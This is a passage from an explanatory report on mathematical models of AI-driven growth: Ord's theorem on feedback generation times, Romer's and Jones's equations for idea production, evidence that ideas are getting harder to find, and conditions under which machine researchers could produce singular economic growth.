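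With R = 1, the research community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices. Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so hardware with the power of ten thousand brains would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make the community infinite about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s.

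He did not believe in the infinity, but he did expect the community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling. That fall had depended on one new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that further technologies would be discovered to continue it.

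### How little acceleration is enough

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put human and machine inventors into the same equations. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies the speed of computers V, so that V = e^W. He then compared three cases:

- People do all the research at a steady pace (dW/dt = 1). Knowledge grows steadily and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law.
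- Computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed (dW/dt = V). Computer speed reaches infinity at a finite date.
- People keep working while computers gradually overtake them (dW/dt = 1 + V). The curve looks like ordinary Moore's law for a long time, then bends upwards and reaches infinity.

The last case is the most realistic. In its early years, forecasters who measured only the speed of computers would have trouble distinguishing it from research by people alone.

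Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. So he looked for the weakest assumption that still gave an infinity. If computer speed is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, growth still reaches infinity in a finite time. Total speed could follow the square if the speed of each computer and the number of computers were both proportional to knowledge.

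In Solomonoff's sum, whether infinitely many generations of computers fit into a finite time depends on how quickly their speed increases. If the first generation takes two years to develop and speeds rise as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the development times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and their total grows without limit. If speeds rise as the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, the times are 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8, and they add up to about 3.3 years. Computers can therefore reach infinite speed in a finite time without doubling in speed each generation. According to Ord, Moravec found the exact threshold, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

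In *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and it would be hard to coordinate ever more computers and people. β and λ describe these effects. Moravec's weaker condition partly accounts for diminishing returns, but not for the difficulty of coordination.

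In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed how small the difference between exponential and singular growth can be. If progress is proportional to A^p, A becomes infinite at time 1 (in his units) when p is 2, and at time 100 when p is 1.01. If progress is instead proportional to A × (1 + log A), A doesn't become infinite in finite time, but it does if the logarithm is squared.

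The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured a law of the finite kind, with progress proportional to A × log(A). This produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the quantity squares at regular intervals, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Ord reports that Kurzweil thought this pattern was already visible in long-run data, and that he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. So the writer most closely associated with the word "singularity" considered a mathematical singularity unlikely. His argument is a good reason to reject a literal infinity, but not to prefer A × log(A) to a hyperbola that breaks down before its final date. The two are so similar that measurements of AI progress are probably too rough to distinguish them.

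### Ord's theorem

All of these equations except the sum treat improvement as continuous, so that a slightly better machine instantly begins to do slightly better research. Real feedback loops have steps. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back, and the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short for anyone to hear, so a continuous equation describes them well enough, but a step in AI development can take months or years.

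The table shows how much this matters in the earlier case of singular growth, where A starts at 1 and rises at 0.1 × A² a year. In the last column, the same improvement arrives in one step at the end of each year.

| Year | Continuous feedback | One step a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 4.29 |
| 10 | no finite value | 6.13 |
| 12 | no value | 19.7 |
| 15 | no value | 16,249 |
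| 20 | no value | about 6 × 10^103 |

With yearly steps, growth is still super-exponential and soon becomes extremely fast, but A never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord points out that this is true however large the steps are.

The only way to get an infinity is for the steps to become shorter. Ord calls the time one turn of the loop takes the generation time, by analogy with populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive turns, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ be the amounts they add to A, which can be any measure of AI capability. His theorem says that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

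- The generation times have a finite sum: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The gains have an infinite sum: ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many turns fit before any date. If the gains add up to a finite amount, A has a ceiling. But if the times add up to a finite amount and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many turns take place before a fixed date and carry A past every finite level. Ord names the first of these two conditions after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Solomonoff's doublings meet both conditions, since the times add up to four years and the gains grow without limit.

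Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord gives two examples to show how sharp this is. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n of a year, and each turn multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so there is no singularity. In the other, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The gains shrink towards zero, yet their sum is infinite while the sum of the times is finite, so there is a singularity. (Ord doesn't specify a unit of time. Years make the examples easier to picture.)

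If A starts at 1 in the first example, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after a little over two years it has 620 digits. In the second, A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but by year 100 it has risen by only about 516. Anyone living through them would say the first was the explosion. The theorem shows which loops reach infinity, but it is a poor guide to which ones are fast. Ord accepts something close to this, saying that a simple tenfold speed-up, which doesn't change the shape of the curve, could already be dangerously fast because it would pack a decade of progress into each year.

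If the doubling time of some AI measure keeps getting shorter, growth is super-exponential. The theorem shows that this common kind of evidence isn't enough to tell whether growth could be singular, because the doubling time depends on both how long a turn takes and how much it adds. In the table's yearly steps, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while each turn still takes exactly a year. Testing whether growth could be singular would require measuring the turns themselves.

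### What happens when the turns stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI research contains many improvement loops of different lengths. Finding a successor to the process that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving the way developers train a large model from scratch takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and plan its work, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably run out of improvements soon if the model inside stays the same.

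Suppose generation time has a minimum. Once it reaches that minimum, A grows linearly if each generation adds a fixed amount, and exponentially if each generation multiplies A by a fixed factor. Ord considers the exponential case quite plausible.

In this made-up example, each turn raises A by 50%. The first turn takes 12 months, and each later turn is 10% shorter than the one before. If this went on forever, A would be infinite after ten years. If turns instead stop shrinking at one month, they reach that length after about nine years, when A has risen roughly 17,000-fold. From then on, A grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite, rising 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year, compared with 50% in the first year.

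Ord uses this idea to divide a possible intelligence explosion into phases, which he numbers from 0:

- Phase 0: people do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI systems do more and more of the work, and generation times fall towards machine speeds. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: research is fully automatic and generation times have reached their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
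- Phase 3: AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

In this picture, a hyperbola might fit phase 1 well and then fail, as von Foerster's did. The speed of phase 2 would depend on the floor, which nobody knows.

Phase 2 also depends on each turn multiplying A by the same factor. A company that can't shorten its loop any further can still put more artificial researchers to work within each turn. If those researchers outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which is what a loop strength above 1 means, the gains per turn will keep growing and so will the growth rate. Estimates of loop strength for AI software therefore still matter to whether growth speeds up, although they can't show that it would ever reach infinity. Ord mentions other possible patterns of gains but doesn't say how likely they are.

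### Human generations and machine generations

Ord's theorem also applies to people. Their generation time is the average age of parents when their children are born, which is roughly 25 years, and biology keeps it well above zero. The sum of human generation times is therefore infinite, so a human-driven singularity, in the sense of a true infinity, was never possible. Von Foerster's curve was bound to fail before November 2026 however many children people chose to have. Kremer's simple model reached infinity only because it assumed that population adjusts to new technology immediately, which amounts to a generation time of zero.

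The conclusion still holds when generations overlap, as human ones do, instead of arriving in 25-year steps. Ord also considers equations in which growth is continuous but depends on the level of A a fixed time earlier, and these can't reach infinity either.

History could still follow a hyperbola for a long time because a generation was short compared with the time the population took to double, just as the steps in the microphone's volume are too short to hear. On von Foerster's curve, each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until 2026. A doubling took about a thousand years, or 40 generations, in the year 1 and about 260 years, or ten generations, in 1500. By 1960 it took 33 years, hardly more than one generation. The curve stopped fitting soon afterwards, but that timing is partly a coincidence. Populations can double in less than a generation if families are large enough,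 and growth slowed because families got smaller.

Human reproduction also limits how fast the population can grow. Even if every woman raised ten children, the population would only grow fivefold every 25 years, which is exponential growth of less than 7% a year. Machines have no equivalent limit, since a company can make as many copies as it has chips to run.

People also improve their research in ways that don't involve having children, such as training more scientists and building better instruments. These loops are shorter, but they still have a minimum length as long as a person has to learn or try something in each one. Two of the alternatives to AI have the same limit. Good's specially bred geniuses would take around twenty years to grow up in each round. The close links between people and computers that Vinge described would speed up the computer's share of the work but leave the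 human share at the speed of human thought.

Neither machine nor human inventors could reach an infinity, so the remaining contrast between them is partly one of degree. If each round of machine self-improvement took three months, a hundred rounds would fit into one human generation. With a 10% gain per round, AI systems would become nearly 14,000 times as efficient, provided that ideas did not become harder to find.

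The rest of the difference is that machine researchers can work on shortening their own generation time, and each success makes the next one come sooner. Human generation time stayed about the same as technology advanced, because better tools did not make children grow up sooner. The machines' advantage lasts only until their generation time reaches its minimum. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI developers to report how long their AI generations currently take, especially the training of new models.

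## 1990 to 2020: why more researchers have not brought faster growth

The number of inventors kept growing after birth rates fell, because rich countries moved more of their people into research. According to Charles Jones (2002), the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75%. The share of American adults who had finished high school also rose, from less than a quarter in 1940 to more than 80% in 1993. If Kremer's simple model were right, having more and better educated inventors should have made technology advance faster and faster, but it didn't.

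### Romer's model

The best-known growth theory from this period makes the same prediction as Kremer's. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) started from the non-rivalry of ideas, as Kremer later did. Romer contrasted a design, which is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy, with the ability to add. A person who can add is only ever in one place, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first.

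His example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a disk drive that holds 20 megabytes. If the firm doubles its factories and workers, it makes twice as many drives and twice as much storage. If it also doubles the design work and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it makes three times the original amount of storage, because the better design improves every drive at no extra cost.

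Inventions also help other inventors. A patent stops rivals from selling an invention, but it doesn't stop them from studying it. In Romer's model, every researcher can therefore draw on all existing designs. The technology level A is the number of designs, and it grows like this:

dA/dt = δ × L × A

This is the idea production equation with no duplicated work (λ = 1) and no rise in difficulty (β = 0). Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ × L, so doubling the research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer measured L in years of education and training rather than the number of people, which let him explain why a large population isn't enough to make a country grow fast.

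Romer acknowledged that his result depends on the exponent of A being exactly 1, and he called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If knowledge raised researchers' productivity any less than proportionally, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He assumed proportionality partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

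### Jones's evidence and the steady growth rate

Charles Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that existing evidence contradicted Romer's equation. The number of scientists and engineers in research and development in the United States had risen more than fivefold since the early 1950s. Under Romer's equation, a fivefold increase in researchers multiplies the growth rate by five, so an economy growing at 2% a year should have reached 10%. In a companion article, Jones pointed out that growth rates had stayed roughly flat while the number of researchers rose exponentially.

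Jones kept Romer's account of where ideas come from but weakened the help that researchers get from existing knowledge. This gives the idea production equation with β above zero, and a growth rate of

δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Growth is steady only if the top and bottom of this fraction rise at the same rate. If research effort L grows at a rate n, the top grows at λ × n. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at β × g. Setting the two equal gives the steady growth rate:

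g = λ × n ÷ β

In this formula, the steady growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are or on their productivity δ. A country with ten million researchers and a country with ten thousand would have the same steady growth rate if both numbers grew at the same percentage rate, although the larger country would be far more advanced.

If λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33%, a year. If research effort then stops growing, the same number of researchers keep working, but their problems get harder. Because β = 3, the cube of the technology level, A, rises each year by a fixed amount, equal to 4% of its value when research effort stopped growing. After 100 years the cube is 5 times as large, so A is about 1.71 times as large and growth has fallen to a fifth of its old rate.

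| Years after the freeze | Growth rate, effort frozen | A, effort frozen | A, effort still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.67% | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 0.44% | 1.44 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.27% | 1.71 | 3.79 |

The last column requires about 55 times as many researchers by year 100 as at the start. A different β would change the growth rates but not the proportion by which they fall. Any economy that has been growing steadily while research effort rises 4% a year (with λ = 1) loses half its growth rate within 25 years after that effort is frozen, and four-fifths within 100.

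The same equation can be used to estimate the effect of suddenly adding many artificial researchers. Suppose research effort jumps 100-fold and then goes back to growing by 4% a year. Technology advances about as much in the first year as it otherwise would have in 40. After ten years, growth has slowed to about 4% a year, and it keeps falling towards 1.33%. Technology ends up 4.6 times as advanced as it would have been without the jump. So if machines differ from people only in degree, progress under Jones's equation speeds up enormously and then slows, unless the number of machines keeps rising. Under Romer's equation, growth would stay 100 times as fast forever.

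Jones's formula also implies that twentieth-century growth had a temporary source. The share of people who work in research can't rise forever, and neither can their years of schooling. Once both level off, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. With population growth of 1% a year and β = 3, technology would grow by a third of a percent a year.

### How many researchers the same progress takes

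Jones's argument used totals for the whole economy, and other economists proposed a different explanation for them. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, suggested that a bigger economy might spend its extra research on variety, such as more types of contraceptives. If each type needs its own researchers to keep improving it, total research rises while each product improves no faster than before, and research on any single product could still be as productive as ever.

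To test this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at individual technologies. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Romer's equation implies that this ratio stays constant. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. The advantage of this measure over a headcount is that it includes what firms spend on laboratories and equipment.

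The best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at the chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. If research had stayed as productive as in 1971, chips would have been improving 18 times as fast. Research productivity fell in the other cases too.

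| What improved | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971 to 2014 | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual American firms | about 10% |
| The whole American economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Every technology may eventually stop yielding improvements, but people keep developing new ones, as semiconductors followed electric power and electric power followed steam. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern within economics. It sorted 300,000 articles into 90 topics and found that topics typically rise, peak and decline while the field's total output keeps growing. The last row shows, however, that new fields have not fully made up for exhausted ones. If they had, research productivity would have held steady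 across the economy as a whole, but Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 41 from the 1930s to the early 2000s. Most of that fall reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, while slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2.

Research productivity falls by 5.1% a year, so it halves roughly every 13 years, and the United States has to double its research effort about that often to keep growing at the same rate.

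### What the figures can and can't show

The estimated 18-fold rise in chip research ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how broadly one defines such research. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overstated the fall in research productivity if they had missed more research in the early years than in the later ones. But even an 8-fold rise is hard to reconcile with constant research productivity. The blog Nintil also mentions a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and again found falling research productivity.

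Duplicated work can't explain the result by itself either. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1, meaning no duplication, so if researchers do repeat one another's work, some of the apparent rise in difficulty is really duplication. But if λ were 0.5 and ideas never got harder to find, an 18-fold rise in researchers should still have made chips improve about four times as fast, and their rate of improvement did not change.

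A better objection is that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early version of the findings, makes this objection and says that chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Doubling that density means adding 32 million times as many transistors as the first doubling did, so needing 25 times as many researchers, the comment's figure, hardly looks like failure. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a more accurate title for their article might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

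The idea production equation fits both descriptions. For Moore's law, research effort grew by about 6.8% a year and chip density by 35%, so the steady-growth formula gives a β of about 0.2. Each doubling of density took only 14% more researchers than the one before. For the whole economy, effort grew by 4.3% a year. If technology grew by around 1.5%, β is about 3, and keeping up the pace takes eight times as many researchers with each doubling of the growth-relevant A.

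So a given amount of progress made new ideas harder to find by much less in chips than in the economy at large. Research productivity still fell faster in chips because the field advanced quickly and used up its easy ideas sooner. The yearly fall in research productivity is therefore a bad guide on its own to β, which determines whether a feedback loop can accelerate. A β of 3 for the economy is also little help in estimating β for AI software, where A measures something else.

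The usual explanation, that ideas have become harder to find, is disputed. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* accepts that the number of researchers has increased enormously without a matching rise in growth, but rejects this explanation. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a forum post, compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel to hold the same speed. The car might be climbing a hill, or its engine might be failing. Similarly, new ideas could be as easy to find as ever but face more barriers to becoming products, or badly designed scientific institutions could be wasting the extra money.

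This seems plausible for the economy as a whole, where productivity depends on many things besides invention. It is less plausible for Moore's law, because transistor counts measure almost directly what chip researchers were trying to achieve, and chip firms were competing to sell the results. The whole-economy figure is probably the weakest evidence about ideas themselves, yet forecasts of economic growth depend on it.

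### Which causes are human?

If research has got harder, part of the reason may be the limits of human researchers. In *The burden of knowledge and the 'death of the Renaissance man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) starts from the fact that people are born knowing nothing. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what each researcher can invent alone, so they depend more on teams.

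Romer had assumed that an engineer today and an engineer a century ago, with the same years of education, differ only in that the engineer today has more knowledge to draw on. Benjamin Jones adds that this knowledge takes effort to learn before it can be used. In support, he points out that inventors have become older at their first patent and work in larger teams. The idea would also explain why doctorates have got longer and academics collaborate more.

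Some of these trends could have other causes, such as competition for academic jobs. New knowledge can also replace old knowledge. For example, engineers don't have to master vacuum tubes before designing a modern chip. The mechanism is hard to doubt, but it is much less clear how much of the fall in research productivity it explains.

Machines would avoid most of this burden. In Romer's terms, a person's skill, such as the ability to add, is tied to one body and lost at death. A trained AI system is software, which Romer listed among the non-rival goods that outlive their makers. Once one system has learned a field, every copy has that knowledge, as Solomonoff's point about copying implies. A short lifespan also wouldn't force a copy to choose between chemistry and physics.

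*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) argues for another human cause, which is that research draws in people who are less suited to it as it expands. Suppose the first thousand researchers are the best available and the next nine thousand are half as good. The headcount has risen tenfold, but the real research effort has risen only 5.5-fold. Dividing progress by headcount therefore overstates how much harder ideas have become to find, because part of the fall in progress per researcher comes from the newer researchers being less suited to the work.

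Using data on earnings in different kinds of work, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially, and that this explains a substantial part of the fall in research productivity. They call that part transitory. The share of workers in research must eventually stop rising, and it will then stop pulling down average ability. If they are right, β is lower than the raw trend suggests, and long-run growth should be somewhat faster than Jones's formula gives with the β from that trend.

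Bloom and colleagues think their method already accounts for much of this. Less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to research spending and therefore to measured research effort. But this correction works only to the extent that pay reflects research ability, and it doesn't apply to plain headcounts such as those Charles Jones used in 1995.

Artificial researchers wouldn't have this problem, since the millionth copy of a system is as able as the first. But identical copies might think of the same things and repeat one another's work more than a varied group of people would, which would lower λ.

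Machines would still face whatever part of the difficulty comes from the ideas themselves. If the easy ways of packing more transistors onto a chip are gone, machines can't find them either. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the difficulty comes from the ideas and how much from human limitations. Suppose half of the β of 3 comes from human limitations, so that machines face a β of 1.5. With effort growing by 4% a year, steady growth would be 2.7% a year instead of 1.3%. That would make a big difference over a century, but growth would still die away if the number of machines stopped rising.

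### Growth with a shrinking population

The world's population may soon start to fall. Forecasters usually expect it to level off at 8 to 10 billion, but women in rich countries now have too few children to replace the population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives averages of 1.8 children per woman in the United States and 1.7 across high-income countries, and asks what happens to economic growth if the rest of the world follows.

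When the number of researchers shrinks, progress continues but adds less and less. The steady-growth formula no longer works here, because with n below zero it gives a negative growth rate, which would mean that people were forgetting inventions. Suppose that in the earlier example, with β = 3 and technology growing by 1.33% a year, the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year from now on. All future research then adds up to 100 years of work by today's number of researchers. The table for frozen effort shows that this much work raises technology to 1.71 times its present level, so in this case technology never exceeds that level.

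A population that stopped growing but did not shrink would have no such ceiling. Its progress would slow down, but its technology would eventually pass any given level. In these models, a birth rate even slightly below replacement is therefore enough to limit living standards. Jones describes this outcome as living standards that stagnate "for a population that vanishes".

Governments could try to raise birth rates, but Jones finds that if they wait too long, even the best policy can lead to the same stagnation. However, his models assume that people do all the research, and the number of artificial researchers could keep rising while the population falls.

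## 2001 to 2023: machine inventors in the equations of economic growth

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay on the cancelled singularity explains why artificial researchers might matter more than any earlier machine. Alexander credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano and calls parts of the argument very speculative. For most of history, people turned wealth into more people, a few of whom were inventors. Industrial societies turned wealth into machines instead. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but can't invent a better tractor, so wealth kept growing without producing inventors as it once had. An AI system that can do research would let people turn wealth into inventors again by buying more computers to run it on. Alexander thinks this could restart hyperbolic growth even if the system weren't much smarter than a person.

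Rich countries already turn money into researchers by sending more people to university. But the share of people who do research can't rise forever, whereas a company can keep buying chips as long as it can pay for them.

Alexander claims that the inventor response θ was high when wealth supported more people, fell when wealth went into tractors instead, and would rise again with AI. He doesn't put numbers on this, but the growth models of Kremer and later economists make that possible.

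### One formula for human and machine inventors

If the number of inventors rises as a power of technology, L = A^θ, we can find θ by tracing what happens to the extra output from a 1% improvement in technology.

In Kremer's farming society, where θ is 3 if labour's share of output is two-thirds, the extra food supports 1% more people. They also work the land and grow another 0.67% of food, which supports another 0.67% of people, who grow another 0.44%, and so on:

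1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3

In general, θ = 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of output that comes from inputs that grow when output rises. Here, the input that grows is people, and land stays fixed.

In a rich country, where extra output no longer leads to more children, θ is 0 once the share of people in research has levelled off.

Now suppose machines do all the research while people still do all the other work. A machine researcher is a piece of capital, like a factory, and society pays for it by saving part of its output. If capital's share of output is one-third, 1% better technology gives 1% more output and eventually 1% more capital. That capital produces another 0.33% of output, which pays for another 0.33% of capital, and so on, so output and capital each eventually rise by a total of 1.5%.

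This assumes that machine researchers remain a fixed share of all capital and that each one always costs the same amount of output. The second assumption may be too cautious, because computing has become cheaper much faster than other goods.

When AI systems improve their own software but the number of chips stays fixed, there is no second round, so θ is 1.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) derived a condition for singular growth that amounts to a loop strength λθ/β above 1. The table below is this report's own calculation, based on their model and those of Kremer and Ord. It assumes λ = 1 (no duplicated work) and β = 3, the rough value for the American economy.

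| Who does the research | What A measures | θ | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a Malthusian society | economy-wide productivity | 3 | 1 |
| People, in a rich society | economy-wide productivity | 0 | 0 |
| Machines, while people do all other work | economy-wide productivity | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Machines improving AI software on fixed chips | AI efficiency | 1 | 0.33 if β were 3 |

The last row is not comparable with the others because its A is AI efficiency, which has its own β that researchers have only recently tried to measure. The β of 3 is only a placeholder. With the β of about 0.2 estimated for chip density, the loop strength would be 5.

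The other three rows do measure the same thing, and they partly support Alexander. Machine researchers bring back a loop that rich societies have lost, but it is only half as strong as the one people had when they lived at subsistence, and too weak for progress to accelerate by itself. Instead, each additional person adds more to progress. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology in the long run grows by 0.67% a year with machine researchers, compared with 0.33% with human ones. If the population doesn't grow, progress still slows towards zero.

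With λ = 1, the loop accelerates whenever β is below θ. Machine researchers would therefore need a β below 1.5 to accelerate it. If half of the measured difficulty of 3 came from human limitations, machines would be exactly at that threshold.

The first row makes it hard to use one value of β for all of history, because a loop strength of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, not acceleration. Kremer's loop strength of 6 came from a β of only 0.6. If growth did accelerate over thousands of years, as Kremer believed, either β was lower then than it has been since the 1930s, or the Bloom estimate reflects something besides the difficulty of finding ideas. The results for machines are uncertain for the same reason, with one exception.

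### Machines that also do the ordinary work

The exception is an economy in which machines do all the production as well as all the research. No input to production is then fixed, so r is 1. The sum that gives θ becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit.

The equations are short. Output depends only on technology and the stock of machines K:

Y = A × K

People save a fixed fraction s of output and spend it on more machines. If nothing wears out,

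dK/dt = s × A × K

A fixed share of the machines do research, so with λ = 1 the idea production equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × K × A^(1−β)

with the research share folded into the constant δ. Dividing the first of these rates by the second shows how many machines society adds for each step in technology:

dK/dA = (s/δ) × A^β

After enough growth, K is therefore proportional to A^(1+β). If β is 3, doubling the technology level goes along with a 16-fold rise in the number of machines. Putting this back into the equation for technology gives

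dA/dt = s/(1+β) × A²

The difficulty parameter has disappeared from the exponent, which is 2 whatever β is. Growth is singular for any positive β, and harder ideas only delay the date. (If λ is below 1, the constant is multiplied by λ and the exponent is still 2.)

This is because machines can multiply even when technology does not improve. If one discovery takes ten times as much research as the last, the machines keep multiplying exponentially until there are ten times as many researchers. Given time, any level of technology in this economy can support any number of machines. Human populations also grew exponentially while they had spare land, but once it ran out, each level of technology supported only a limited number of people. When β is 3, K rises as the fourth power of A along the actual path, which corresponds to a θ of 4 and a loop strength of 1.33.

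A worked example separates the effect of machine inventors from the effect of machine workers. In all three columns, people save a fifth of output, capital is initially worth three years of output and never wears out, and β is 3. Technology initially improves by 1.67% a year, and the human population stays constant. The figures are yearly growth rates of output.

| Year | Machines invent, people do the rest | People invent, machines do the rest | Machines do everything |
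|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 9.2% | 12.5% |
| 40 | 2.7% | 10.2% | 25% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 10.6% | 50% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 11.0% | no finite value |

Growth slows down when machines only invent. When they only produce, growth is fast from the start but hardly accelerates. It becomes explosive only when machines do both, and even then the difference takes some time to become noticeable. After 20 years, growth is 12.5% if machines do both, compared with 9.2% if humans still do the inventing.

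The table leaves out any sudden increase in the number of researchers on the day machines take over, which would give a large one-off boost in the first and last columns. The table also assumes that capital never wears out. If capital wore out at 5% a year, a fully automated economy would initially grow at 3.3% a year, and the infinity would move from year 60 to roughly year 90. If capital wore out faster than people replaced it, the stock of machines would shrink at first and there might be no explosion.

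### How much automation is enough

Aghion and colleagues separate two kinds of explosive growth. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, which is the same as singular growth, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Full automation of production gives Type I, provided technology keeps improving at a steady pace for reasons outside the model. Output then grows at that pace plus s × A, so its growth rate rises with A. In the example above, if people kept technology improving by 1.67% a year, output would be growing by about 20% a year after 60 years. The figures in the middle column of the table are lower because the progress of a constant number of human researchers would keep slowing.

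Full automation of research can give Type II, and people usually cite the paper for this result. In that example, however, people alone produce the goods and machines do only research, so θ is 1 and growth is singular only if β is below 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones say that innovation seems to be getting harder, which points to a higher β, and Charles Jones also co-wrote the study that gives a β of about 3. On that evidence, automating research alone would not cause a singularity, and it is a little misleading to cite the paper as showing that it would.

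The paper's third example shows that singular growth doesn't require complete automation. Suppose machines do some of the tasks in production and research, and one task can substitute for another fairly easily. The share of production tasks that machines do then acts as r, and the share of research tasks acts as λ. In one illustration, machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and ideas get harder to find at a modest rate (β = 0.5). Growth is then singular if 1% better technology directly raises output by more than 0.5%.

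With β at 3, that much automation is not nearly enough. If output were proportional to technology and half of production were automated, θ would be 2, and the loop strength would reach only 0.67 even if machines did all the research.

This result holds, but the last step of its published proof is wrong. Jones acknowledges the error in a note added to his online copy and says that the economist Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof. A later note links to another proof, by ChatGPT.

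Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, state a similar condition for the case where machines do all of the research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, find that growth is hyperbolic if

r + λ/β > 1

This rearranges the requirement that loop strength exceed 1. They take λ/β to be 0.32, from the same study of the American economy, so r must be above 0.68. Doubling all the inputs that people can buy with output would then have to raise production by more than about 60%.

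Today r is about one-third, because capital, unlike labour, can be bought. For r to reach 0.68, machines would have to take over roughly half of the work that people now do, measured by wages.

The threshold again assumes that tasks can substitute for one another. If they can't, the tasks left to people could hold back everything else, and Aghion and colleagues find a singularity only when machines do every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that later models differ on this. Growth stays bounded in some of them, but one allows a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

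In their last example, Aghion and colleagues assume an intelligence explosion and ask whether it would also cause explosive economic growth. They divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and let an AI system improve itself at the cognitive ones without limit. If production also needs physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest, because better thinking alone doesn't increase the amount of physical work done. Growth becomes explosive only if the AI system can also keep inventing better ways of doing the physical work. So even a strong software loop (the last row of the first table) wouldn't by itself determine what happens to economic growth.

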